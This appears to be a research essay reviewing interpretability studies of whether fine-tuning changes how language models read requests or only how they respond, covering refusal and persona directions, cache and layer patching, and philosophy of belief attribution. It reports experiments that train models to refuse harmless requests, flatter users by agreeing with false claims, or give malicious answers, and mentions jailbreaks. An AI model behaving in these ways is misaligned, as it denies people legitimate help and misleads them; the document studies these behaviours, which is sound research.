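A model may form a refusal signal and still not refuse. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied how refusal interacts with a compliant persona, where a persona is the character a model adopts in its replies. The direction for the compliant persona was nearly unrelated to the direction for the ordinary assistant persona (cosines of 0.10 in Llama 3.1 and 0.13 in Qwen2.5). It was also not simply the opposite of the refusal direction (cosines of −0.18 and −0.28).

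With this persona active, strengthening the refusal signal at layer 14 did not make either model refuse noticeably more often, but strengthening it at layer 22 did. Removing the persona's component at layer 20 brought refusals back to nearly their usual rate, while removing a random component at layer 22 made almost no difference. Zhong and Li conclude that the models compute refusal in earlier layers and that the persona affects whether they express it in later layers.

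The response policy thus has at least two parts, and training could change how often a model refuses by altering either. Training could also change the persona, which might affect how the model judges requests as well as how it replies. The persona experiments measured refusals, so they don't show whether the persona affects judgement, but the inverted question could test this.

### The last token of the instruction

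The most serious objection to the harm signal comes from a control analysis of small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the identity of the instruction's last token explained 97–99% of the signal's variance.

The likely cause is the choice of examples. In the instructions used to find the direction, 84% of the harmful ones and 19% of the harmless ones ended in a word. A probe that detected only whether an instruction ended in a word would therefore classify 84% of the harmful instructions and 81% of the harmless ones correctly.

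This matters most for the fine-tuning result, because fine-tuning doesn't change how an instruction ends. A signal that tracked the last token would stay the same even if the model's judgement had changed completely. The steering results are harder to attribute to sentence endings, because a direction that represented only the ending of a sentence should not make a model answer that a cake recipe could cause harm. Still, a direction can mix information about harm with information about endings, and the steering effect may come only from the information about harm. The models in this analysis had just 1 billion weights, so larger models may not have the same problem.

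One remedy is to subtract from each instruction's score the average score of all instructions that end in the same token. Every score from the probe that detects only final words would then be zero. After Chang and colleagues made this correction, scores from separately pretrained models still had an average correlation of 0.74 in the 21 groups of models where the last token had dominated in every run. The direction therefore contains something the models share besides the last token, though that something need not be harm.

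Other features of the wording can also make a probe's results misleading. Maruyama and Pace found that harm directions ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones with an AUC of about 0.9 in a network that had barely begun training and could not have understood either kind. Rewording the test prompts lowered the AUC to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A convincing answer to the objection would start with pairs of requests that differ in harm but share their last token and most of their wording. Reblitz-Richardson's example pairs nearly meet this description. In one pair, the first request asks for help embezzling an employer's funds, the second asks for help handling them honestly, and both end in a full stop. Researchers could derive the harm direction from such pairs, check it on reworded requests, and then measure the signal along it before and after fine-tuning. If the signal remained stable, and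 the fine-tuned model still answered the inverted question correctly with neutral labels, the last token could not explain the result.

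## Swapping internal states between the original and the tuned model

Patching replaces some of a network's activations to see whether the output changes, so unlike a probe, it tests whether the network uses them. Patching between a model and its fine-tuned version also lets one network process the request while the other generates the reply. The results are harder to interpret than they seem, and may not directly show whether training changed the model's reading of the request or its response policy.

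### One model for the prompt, the other for the reply

Patching usually involves one model and two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in" and inserts some of them into the Colosseum run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", those activations help determine which landmark the model is dealing with.

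When researchers patch between models, the prompt stays the same and the weights differ. The two models are similar enough that the activations of one usually still work in the other. For the poem, the base model could process the poem and the request while the tuned model writes the reply, or the other way round. With the earlier numbers, the probability of praise should be:

| Processes the prompt | Writes the reply | If the reading changed | If the policy changed |
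|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Tuned | Base | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Base | Tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Tuned | Tuned | 0.76 | 0.76 |

These predictions assume that the network interprets the request while it processes the prompt, and applies its policy only once the reply begins.

Copying the tuned model's activations into the base model tests whether they are sufficient to produce the new behaviour, while the reverse swap tests whether the tuned activations are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If praise required both the tuned model's activations over the prompt and its weights during the reply, both swaps would lead to criticism. If either were enough, both swaps would lead to praise. A researcher who ran only one swap could mistake these cases for the simpler ones in the table.

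### Twelve trained behaviours

Loos and Eberle ran both swaps by exchanging the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three could already follow instructions, so the "original" models were not base models in the usual sense. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged.

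Each model learned 12 behaviours in separate training runs. Four were conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only a number. Four were dispositions. Three of these came from training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which can make a model give malicious answers on unrelated topics. The fourth was sycophancy, or agreeing with users' false claims. The other four were capabilities: extracting shipping records in a particular format, labelling the parts of a spoken command (semantic parsing), and writing Georgian and Hungarian words in phonetic symbols.

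The researchers swapped three different amounts of the cache: the prompt without its last token, the whole prompt, or the prompt and the reply. In the last case, one model generated every word of the reply using the other model's keys and values for all earlier tokens. They sampled 20 replies to each of 43 to 150 prompts.

Conventions and dispositions mostly transferred with the cache. The original model answered in German when it generated text from the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model stopped answering in German when it used the original model's cache. Some habits transferred only partially. In the original Qwen2.5, the rate of avoiding capitals reached only about 48%. After training on bad medical advice, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 gave malicious answers 7.2% of the time. The original model normally gave none, but with the largest swap it gave them 4.8% of the time. Capabilities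 mostly did not transfer, although some of the skill with phonetic symbols did.

Combining the two directions gives four possible outcomes:

| | The fine-tuned model needs its own cache | The fine-tuned model can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Its cache is enough for the original model** | German, no capitals, refusal, malicious answers, sycophancy; step-by-step reasoning on Qwen | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
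| **Its cache is not enough** | Malicious answers on Qwen, if the swap leaves out the last prompt token | Shipping records, semantic parsing, Georgian, Hungarian |

Step-by-step reasoning on Llama is a weak example of its category, because the original Llama already reasoned this way fairly often.

To find which tokens mattered, Loos and Eberle swapped the cache one position at a time. With the fine-tuned model supplying the first k positions, they compared the original model's next-token probabilities with those of both unmodified models:

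s(k) = D_original(k) / (D_original(k) + D_tuned(k))

Each D is the average distance (KL divergence) from one unmodified model's probabilities, so s is 0 when the patched model behaves like the original and 1 when it behaves like the fine-tuned one.

On Qwen2.5, the score for German and several other behaviours rose during the system prompt, the standing text before the user's message. It barely changed over the user's words, then rose again at the chat-format tokens after them, especially the last. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt. For its conventions and dispositions, the score was still between 0.02 and 0.17 when the swap had reached the end of the user's words. Nearly all the shift came from the nine formatting tokens that followed. These tokens were the same in every training example, so training could consistently attach a behaviour to them.

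### Why the location does not settle the question

A model that is asked in English for a packing list and writes a sensible one in German has understood the request and has a habit of answering in German. But the habit follows whichever model processed the prompt, so the predictions for the poem would wrongly count it as a changed reading. The prompt's representations carry the habit, which shows that a response policy can take effect before the reply begins.

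The results for individual tokens support this. Activations in the system prompt cannot depend on a later message, so whatever training stored there cannot be an interpretation of that message. It could still affect how the model interprets the message, but a standing tendency to answer in German would explain the results without that effect.

Loos and Eberle suggest that this kind of training works like learned steering, which activates something the original model can already do. That would also explain why capabilities mostly did not transfer with the cache. The original model can follow any of the four conventions if a user asks, whereas the parsing task used 117 intents and 77 other labels that appeared only in the training data. Other researchers have trained caches that match fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, so the result reflects where ordinary fine-tuning puts a skill rather than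 a limit on what a cache can hold.

Semantic parsing is a useful contrast with German because the task is to state what a command asks for. Of the 12 behaviours, it was the most likely to involve a new interpretation of the request, yet it did not transfer with the cache. The original model probably understood the commands already and lacked only the labels. Still, a researcher who treated the cache as the model's interpretation of the request would have classified both behaviours wrongly, or at least for the wrong reason.

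The location of the change also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. At the rate used in the main experiments, the tuned Qwen2.5 never answered in German when it generated replies using the original model's cache. At ten times that rate, it answered in German 64% of the time, and at twenty times, 86%. The original model still answered in German in 78–97% of replies when it used the tuned model's cache.

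When the researchers trained all the weights at a high learning rate, the tuned model still replied in German 97% of the time when given the original model's cache. The original model replied in German only 21% of the time when given the tuned model's cache. The same habit, learned from the same examples, had moved from the cache into the weights that produce the reply. It would be strange if a higher learning rate had turned a misreading of the instructions into a policy about how to respond.

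A swap would be more informative if combined with a second-route test. Suppose the tuned model processes the poem and the request, and the base model then continues from that cache twice, once to write the reply and once to complete a sentence about whether the poet was hoping for criticism or encouragement. Because the base model gives the answer, training can't have changed the step from interpretation to answer.

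With the earlier numbers, the base model should choose "encouragement" about 77% of the time if the cache contains a changed reading, and about 23% of the time if it contains only a tendency to praise. But a tendency to praise could make kind-sounding answers more likely in general. The researcher should therefore include cases where the poet plainly wanted criticism, and check that the base model still answers that the poet wanted criticism.

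### Swaps after ordinary post-training

Laubrock used patching to study the early stages of real post-training, comparing the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus with their versions after supervised fine-tuning. The models again had to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. On textbook summaries, fine-tuning lowered Apertus's sensitivity (d′) from 0.43 to −0.04 and OLMo 2's from −0.12 to −0.50.

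Laubrock swapped activations between the base and fine-tuned models halfway through the 32 layers. Swapping them over the text being judged made almost no difference, but swapping them over the question and answer cue that followed the text transferred the whole change. Apertus's fine-tuned version recovered to 0.41 with the base model's activations at those later positions, and the base model fell to −0.42 with the fine-tuned ones.

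This is good evidence that, by the middle of the network, the change lay in how the models used their representation of the text, not in the representation itself. In the lower layers, however, the activations over the text carried roughly a quarter to two thirds of the change in Apertus, depending on the layer and direction, but none of it in OLMo 2.

The result doesn't show whether the models understood the question differently or only answered it differently, because the exchanged positions included the question and both changes would have appeared there. For the chat messages, Laubrock tested the question's own words separately. The base version of Apertus had a d′ of −0.23, which fell to −0.46 with the fine-tuned activations over the question's words and to −0.75 with them over everything after the text. A little under half of the change appeared while the model was processing the question,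 but that part could also be early preparation of the answer.

Laubrock also joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. In OLMo 2, the first six layers of the fine-tuned model produced the full loss of sensitivity when all the layers above them came from the base model. The weight changes responsible were therefore near the bottom of the network, even though swapping activations over the question had its clearest effect much higher up.

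A component whose activations strongly affect the output may only be collecting signals from elsewhere. To address this, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copy the weights of one component at a time from a tuned model into its base model. They then measure how far this restores an internal direction associated with following instructions. In their account, components in shallow layers supply the signal, attention heads in middle layers collect and route it, and later components turn it into text.

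Sun and colleagues found the direction by comparing prompts with and without an instruction, so it may represent what the task is, a readiness to do it, or both. We therefore can't assume that the beginning of this sequence is reading and the end is responding. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) leaves a similar ambiguity. It reports that patching had most of its effect on preferred answers in the middle layers of a small Llama model, which shows where a change is but not what kind of change it is.

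### Crossing early and late layers

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, asks whether the changes in a tuned model's late layers work by themselves or depend on changes in its earlier layers. Zhou runs a base model B and its tuned descendant D from the same prompt until they first disagree about the most likely next token. Let t⁺ be the token that D prefers and t⁻ the token that B prefers. The measure is

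Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻)

where a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. U says which model supplied the activations up to a fixed boundary, usually about 60% of the way through the network, and L says which model supplied the layers after it. The four combinations give

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

Δ_B is the effect of using the tuned late layers with the base model's early computation, and Δ_D is their effect with the tuned model's early computation. If C is positive, the late changes work better when the early changes are also present.

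Suppose that the tuned model would begin its reply to the poet with "Lovely" and the base model with "Forced". These invented numbers show three ways in which training could have moved the margin in favour of "Lovely" from −2 to 3:

| What training changed | Y(U_B, L_B) | Y(U_B, L_D) | Y(U_D, L_B) | Y(U_D, L_D) | Δ_B | Δ_D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late layers only | −2 | 3 | −2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
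| Early layers only | −2 | −2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, with the late changes depending on the early ones | −2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

C measures how far the changes in the early and late layers depend on each other, so it is zero when training changed only one of the two. C would therefore not detect a change in how the model reads instructions if that change were entirely within the early layers and the late layers responded to it as before. For this reason, C needs to be reported with at least Δ_B, as Zhou recommends.

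The method gave very different results for different kinds of training. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned on mathematics, the late layers raised the margin on mathematical prompts by 3.43 after the base model's early computation and by 3.28 after OpenMath2's own, so C was close to zero. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion weights, the corresponding averages were 0.76 and 2.44, so C was 1.68.

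Further pretraining of Llama on code or biomedical text left C near zero on a general set of prompts. In the Tülu series, which starts from the same Llama model, C was 0.46 after supervised tuning, 1.73 after preference training and 2.20 in the final model. The late changes made by instruction tuning therefore depend on changes to earlier computation, and are not just a new final stage added to an otherwise unchanged network. But the earlier changes could just as easily contain a habit, such as answering in German, as a new way of reading instructions.

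### Learning what an invented code means

Zhou also ran a controlled experiment in which training gave a cue a new meaning. Two copies of a model learned to give answers as plain text, in the standard data formats JSON and XML, or backwards. One copy learned from ordinary instructions that named the form, and the other from invented codes such as "::DAX::", each standing for one form. Both copies had the same problems, correct responses and amount of training. On new problems, both produced the requested form at least 99.8% of the time.

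Zhou repeated this three times with each of two base models:

| Base model | Run | C, ordinary instructions | C, invented codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

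The codes raised C in every run, by an average of 5.56 on Qwen and 4.18 on Llama. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already represent the right form when given an ordinary instruction, whereas the tuned model has to compute what a code stands for before its late layers can use it.

Zhou changed the scoring during the analysis because the original method compared the two copies against different alternative tokens in 466 of 468 test cases. Scoring only the correct token gives smaller but still positive differences of 2.15 on Qwen and 4.13 on Llama.

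This case is useful for calibrating the method because it is one of the few in which we know that training taught a model what a cue means. It shows that C can respond to such a change, but not that C responds only to such changes, because neither copy learned a pure habit. A third copy, trained to answer in JSON whatever the instruction, would be a useful control. If C rose as much in that copy as it did with the codes, a high C would not be evidence that training had changed how a model understands an instruction.

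The values of C also mean little by themselves. On Llama, C was negative in two of the three runs with codes, even though the models had certainly learned the codes. Ordinary instruction-tuned models averaged 1.68. C was informative only when compared with its value in a matched copy, and nobody has a matched copy of a commercial model that differs only in whether training changed its understanding of "honest opinion".

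That phrase also differs from an invented code because the base model already associates it with several meanings. Training could change the relative strength of these associations without adding a new one, and that change might have little effect on C.

The model may not have fully understood the codes, because Zhou tested only its answers. It could have learned that "::DAX::" is followed by a particular opening character without being able to report which format the code requests. Asking the model to name the format, or to judge whether someone else's answer followed the code, would help show whether it understood.

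### The same attention heads, different behaviour

Other studies look for the components that perform a task and check whether tuning replaced them. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked what one box contained. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, while a version tuned on conversations scored 67%.

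The researchers found 72 attention heads in Llama that could do the task almost by themselves. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, Llama still scored 66%. The same 72 heads scored 72% and 73% in the two arithmetic models, better than the full original model. The heads also worked the same way in all three models. Some found the position of the right object in the text, others passed that position on, and a final group used it to fetch the object's name.

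Prakash and colleagues then patched the fetching heads' output from an arithmetic model into Llama, which was enough to raise Llama to the arithmetic model's accuracy. Patching in the output of the heads that pass on the position also helped. The tuned mechanisms were larger, with about 175 heads that included most of the original ones, but the original model could use their improved signals without further training. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened an existing computation, unlike the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found in small models, which transformed the computation's result.

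Working out which box holds the apple is part of understanding a text, and the arithmetic models did it better using largely the same heads. So a preserved mechanism doesn't show that tuning left the model's understanding unchanged.

The same caution applies to Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, who studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has memorised. A typical prompt was "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of", which a model could complete with "basketball" from the prompt or "soccer" from memory. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models, using both this short form and a longer passage with invented supporting details. These are the shares of prompts on which each model gave the false answer:

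| Model | Short form, base | Short form, tuned | Long passage, base | Long passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

Tuning made the models much more likely to reject a bare false statement, but the most important attention heads were largely the same. The overlap between the base and tuned models was 0.60 to 0.82, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no heads in common. The connections between components overlapped less, at 0.39 to 0.61. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt's answer cut the rate of false answers by 0.31 to 0.83 in the base models. The effect was smaller in the tuned models, which gave fewer false answers to begin with. Suppressing random heads had almost no effect.

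Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning reweights an existing circuit rather than building a new one. This conclusion about the mechanism is consistent with tuning having changed the model's understanding or only its responses. The base model may interpret the first sentence as text to be continued consistently, while the tuned model interprets it as a mistake. Or both may interpret it the same way, with the tuned model giving more weight to memory. The same heads could produce the final choice in either case.

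The tuned models still followed most of the long passages, so they had not learned a general policy of trusting memory over the prompt. Why the long passages were persuasive is less clear. They contained supporting details, but unlike the short prompts, they also repeated the false answer several times and ended with an explicit question. Testing a short prompt that ends with a question, or a long one that mentions the false answer only once, would separate these explanations. The researchers also tested the tuned models without their usual chat format, so the shift might be different in normal use.

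They left patching between the models for future work. Inserting the tuned model's activations on the false sentence into the base model could show whether tuning changed how the network processes that sentence or only how it uses the result later. Even a clear answer would be stronger evidence of where the change occurred than of what kind of change it was, as the German experiment showed.

### Hybrids that neither model would produce

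A patched network is in a state that neither original model would reach by itself, so its behaviour may be an effect of the mixture. When Laubrock put the first eight fine-tuned layers of Apertus below the base model's upper layers, the hybrid had a d′ of −0.50, well below both the fine-tuned model's −0.04 and the base model's 0.43. With only the first fine-tuned layer, the hybrid scored 0.73, higher than either original model. Laubrock tested 18 hybrids of each model on the textbook summaries, and six from Apertus and four from OLMo 2 scored reliably outside the range between the base and fine-tuned models' scores.

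Laubrock also tested hybrids made by joining the same layers on a task that fine-tuning had hardly affected, judging whether statements of fact were true. None of the 14 Apertus hybrids and only one of the 14 OLMo 2 hybrids fell outside the range, so joining layers does not disrupt every judgement. But the models were good at this task, whereas they were close to guessing on the summaries, where a small disturbance can easily change which texts seem more AI-like. Laubrock acknowledges that a fair control would need a task on which the models were also near chance and which fine-tuning had not affected.

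In Loos and Eberle's experiment, models fine-tuned for semantic parsing repeated themselves endlessly in 17–41% of replies when all of their cache came from the original model, so a low score there doesn't by itself show that the skill depended on the cache. Such loops were rare in the other tasks, and where the researchers used another model to rate coherence, patched replies scored about as well as normal ones.

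Zhou checked whether tuning might have rotated the activations so that the two models' vectors no longer matched. Correcting for this rotation changed the average C only from 1.609 to 1.615. C was also positive at every boundary Zhou tried, from 40% of the way through the network to the final layer. These checks make a simple mismatch unlikely, but they apply only to the choice of a single token, and Zhou did not let the hybrids write whole answers.

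Sometimes a swap has little effect because other parts of the network compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the heads that normally do a job. In one study, backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss. So if a tuned model still praises the poem after one set of its heads is given the base model's activations, those heads may still matter a good deal in normal use. The conclusions also apply only to the kinds of prompt tested. A swap that compares two ways of asking for an opinion can't reveal components that respond to both in the same way.

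Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and the largest had 32 billion. Narrow LoRA training is also a poor guide to commercial post-training, which is much longer and covers many behaviours at once. Higher learning rates made the fine-tuned models less dependent on their own cache, so heavily trained models might depend on it less than the LoRA versions did. There is some evidence that released models still depend on their own cache. Loos and Eberle cite an experiment in which instruction-tuned models generated replies using their base models' caches, and most of the models became more harmful.

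## Where the distinction breaks down

Researchers found exactly which tokens carried a tuned model's habit of answering in German, but the location alone would have suggested the wrong kind of change. More measurements may settle such cases. However, even complete knowledge of a network might reveal no fact that makes "its reading changed" true and "its policy changed" false. Several arguments support this possibility, and each has at least a partial answer.

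### If behaviour is all there is

The linguist Roni Katzir denies that language models have a competence separate from their behaviour. People who stumble over a nested sentence such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" can often work it out with more time. Katzir gave GPT-3.5 a similar sentence and asked what the mouse and the cat had done. The model answered that the sentence made no sense, and gave the same answer when told to think a bit longer. Katzir concluded that a model's failures are failures of competence.

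Hu and Levy think the underlying point is about how the network operates. Its design, weights and the preceding text fix the probabilities for the next word, and it computes them in full every time. Nothing in this process corresponds to a speaker being tired or distracted. On this view, a tuned model that praises poems has no frank reading that its praise fails to express.

Katzir's test did not give GPT-3.5 more time, though, because the model replied at once. Hu and Levy point out that models can correct errors by writing out their reasoning first. Katzir could answer that the written reasoning is a new input, and that the probabilities for the old input are still just as wrong. Whether this matters depends on what we count as the model. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish a trained network from the same network with resources it uses while running, such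 as a person's step-by-step prompting. A claim about competence may be true of only one of them.

Hu and Levy propose looking for competence in the probabilities a model assigns to sentences. This restores the distinction between competence and performance, at least for grammar. Katzir objects that being likely is different from being grammatical, although comparing two nearly identical sentences reduces this problem. The proposal helps less with the poem, because probabilities don't directly show how the model interpreted the request.

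Millière's closer counterpart to the linguists' distinction is a network that misrepresents a sentence, as in an experiment he describes. Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to detect from a network's activations whether a verb should be singular or plural. When the network chose the wrong form, they shifted its activations slightly to move the probe's prediction towards the right answer, and the network's accuracy improved. The network seems to have been applying a sound rule to a faulty representation of the sentence, much as a model might apply its old policy to a misread request.

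*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) defines competence using interventions on a model's representations. An English verb agrees with its subject in number, even when a phrase such as "a genus of apes" comes between them. A competent model's choice of verb should therefore change when experimenters alter its representation of the subject's number, and stay the same when they alter its representation of the extra phrase. Two models could give identical answers to ordinary sentences and still differ in competence because one relies on the wrong property.

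Even if Katzir is right, much of the distinction still holds. A model's behaviour includes its reply to a request, its paraphrases of the request, and its judgements of other people's replies. Training could change all of these or only some, and that difference can exist without any competence hidden behind the behaviour.

### What the training signal mixes together

Nothing in the standard training of a language model rewards it directly for recording what a user wants. Let h_i be the activations at position i. Training affects them only through

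L = −Σ_{t>i} log P(u_t | u_1, …, u_{t−1})

or, in reinforcement learning, through the reward for the tokens that follow. A vector that recorded the poet's wishes perfectly but made no difference to any later token would get no credit for it. If training rewards praise, it will strengthen whatever in h_i leads to praise. That could be a record that the poet wants comfort, or the beginnings of a compliment. The activations over a request therefore mix what the user asked with what the model is going to do, and perhaps "reading" and "policy" don't correspond to separate things in the network at all.

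A mixture can still have parts that change separately. Millière reviews work which found that BERT, a network trained to fill in missing words, encodes the grammatical number of nouns and of verbs in different subspaces of its activations. Information passes from one subspace to the other in the middle layers. A noun's number is a fact about the text, while a missing verb's number is closer to a decision about what to write. BERT learned to encode the two separately even though its training rewarded only correct predictions.

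This might happen because one record of what a person wanted helps to predict several possible continuations. In ordinary text, a request for an honest opinion may be followed by the opinion, by thanks for it, or by a complaint that it was too kind. If the record helped to predict only one of these, it would be much less likely to be separate from the preparation of that output.

We can test whether a particular network has separable parts. Suppose that pushing the tuned model's activations in one direction raises both its rate of praise and how often it says that the poet wanted encouragement by 30 percentage points. Pushing in another direction raises praise by 30 points but doesn't change how often it says the poet wanted encouragement. We could then check which of these directions training moved. Steering along the harm direction was like the first case, because it changed both refusals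 and judgements of harm.

If every intervention changed both outputs in the same proportion, the network would have no separate parts for training to change, and the question would have no answer for that network. But failing to find separate parts is weak evidence that there are none. Davies and colleagues describe experiments in which a linear method erased a property from a network's early layers, but later layers recovered it, probably because the network also stored the property in a form that the method missed.

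### Beliefs that depend on aims

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a dog and unattended food to illustrate how beliefs, desires and actions depend on one another. When a dog creeps towards a plate, we infer that it believes there is food on it, because we already know that dogs want food. If we know two of the three, we can often work out the third. With a language model we know only the actions, because we are as uncertain about its desires as about its beliefs. In a plain conversation, its words are its only actions, so we have no other behaviour to check them against.

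Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion. Interpretationism, a view associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, holds roughly that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*). On this view, an interpreter has to attribute beliefs and aims together, so that in combination they make sense of everything the system does.

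The tuned model's praise is consistent with two accounts of its beliefs and aims. It may believe that the poet wants encouragement and aim to give people what they ask for, or it may believe that the poet wants criticism and aim to be liked. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer may be unable to work out which account is true. If both accounts explained all of the model's behaviour equally well, an interpretationist would have to say that neither was more correct and that there was no further fact for the observer to find.

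The problem remains even if we reject interpretationism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a rival account, on which believing something means being disposed to act as if it were true, given one's desires and needs. On this account too, nobody can infer a belief from behavior without also determining the desires.

The best reply is that someone interpreting a neural network can use more than its behaviour. The philosopher David Lewis imagined working out a man's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about him, including those about his brain. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a version for AI that starts from a system's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Lewis's task was an idealisation, but researchers can have nearly all of these facts about a network. The result would be a "thought log", a running list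 of the system's judgements and goals. A log for the poem would list the model's judgement about what the poet wants separately from the model's own goal. No broad and reliable method for producing such a log exists yet.

Chalmers discusses two principles that limit how an interpreter can fill in the entries. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. Under the use principle, what it represents depends on the processing and behaviour it leads to. A network trained on the board game Othello satisfied both. Researchers could tell from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece, and when they changed the activations from black to white, the network made moves that suited a white piece. Attributing a reading of the poet's request to the model would need similar support. Some internal state should occur with requests for criticism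 however people word them, and changing that state should change the model's reply, its paraphrase and its judgement of other replies accordingly.

These constraints rule out many packages but not all. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither principle is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open. What a poet wants is also fairly abstract. Suppose that during training, the people who wanted encouragement were nearly always the people who rewarded praise. A state that correlates with one then correlates with the other, and it leads to praise either way. Its content could be "this person wants encouragement", which is a reading, or "this person will reward praise", which is already partly a policy. A poet who wants criticism but rates praise highly would separate the two,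 but if the network responds to such poets erratically, its state may have no precise content to discover.

Theories of content also disagree about which correlations count. Teleological theories give most weight to the environment in which a state evolved or was learned, and informational theories to its current environment. Suppose a state that correlated with requests for comfort during pretraining now responds to "honest opinion" as well. The tuned model misreads the phrase if pretraining fixed the state's content, but not if present correlations fix it, because the state then represents a wider class of requests. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model misreads the phrase, because they accept different theories.

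### What the model would do if it tried

Another way to separate a capacity from its use is to ask what would happen if the model tried. Harding and Sharadin say in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model can do X if, under some set of conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at X. They call producing such directed output "trying" for convenience, without supposing that the model has a will.

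Changing the input can test whether a model is trying to do a task. If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "what is" becomes "what is the sum of". A model told to output 57 whatever the question fails this test, even though 57 is the correct sum of 23 and 34.

Harding and Sharadin argue that preference training leaves most capabilities as they were and changes how often the model tries to use them. They point out that such training changes the model relatively little and discourages large departures from its original outputs, and that a little further training or a clever prompt can often undo the effect. Their account fits a changed reading of instructions as well as a changed policy, though it sounds more like the latter. If a poet asks for an "honest opinion" of a poem, a model might not try to criticise it because it takes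 the request as a plea for comfort, or because it understands the request but tries to please the poet instead. We therefore still need the distinction between reading and policy to explain why the model isn't trying.

The account also has trouble with extreme cases. If training were so effective that no prompt could get the model to attempt a criticism, it would be natural to say that the model had lost the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin doubt that this conditional has a definite truth value, because their notion of trying is so minimal. One possible fix is to count only actions that are practically available to the model. They suggest measuring availability by the probability the model gives to text that would carry out the action. A response policy consists of these probabilities, so what the model *can* do would then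 depend partly on its policy.

Some researchers define capability without mentioning trying at all. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a question is within a model's capability if the probability p of a correct answer in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the tuned model criticises whenever it doesn't praise, it criticises 24% of the time. The probability that it criticises at least once in ten attempts is then 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 0.94, so by this standard it can still criticise.

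These definitions depend on an arbitrary threshold. A behaviour with a probability of 0.005 counts as a capability at one end of that range of thresholds but not at the other. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats correct answers as effectively impossible for a model when 128 attempts produce none, which puts the true rate below about 3/128, or 2.3%, with 95% confidence. A behaviour with a probability of 0.005 would fail to appear in 128 attempts slightly more than half the time. The definitions also cover only what a model can produce, which doesn't show how it understands a request, because it can produce criticism under either reading.

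Harding and Sharadin's test is more useful here because researchers can apply it to how the model reads an instruction. They check whether the output changes when the user wants something different and stays the same when only the wording changes. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test can't separate two aims that would always lead to the same behaviour, and that in a task like translation almost any change to the input is relevant. They suggest that such cases may require looking inside the model.

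### Several readings of one request

A model's reading of a request may differ from one output to another, though each reply so far has assumed that it reads a request in one way at a time. GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme that it then failed to follow, and Hu and Levy's models often gave answers about a sentence that didn't match what their probabilities implied. Chalmers describes a network that researchers had edited so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited network advised flying to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't supply the tower's name when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called". The edit had changed only some of the outputs that depend on the tower's location, so there is no simple answer to where the network thinks the tower is.

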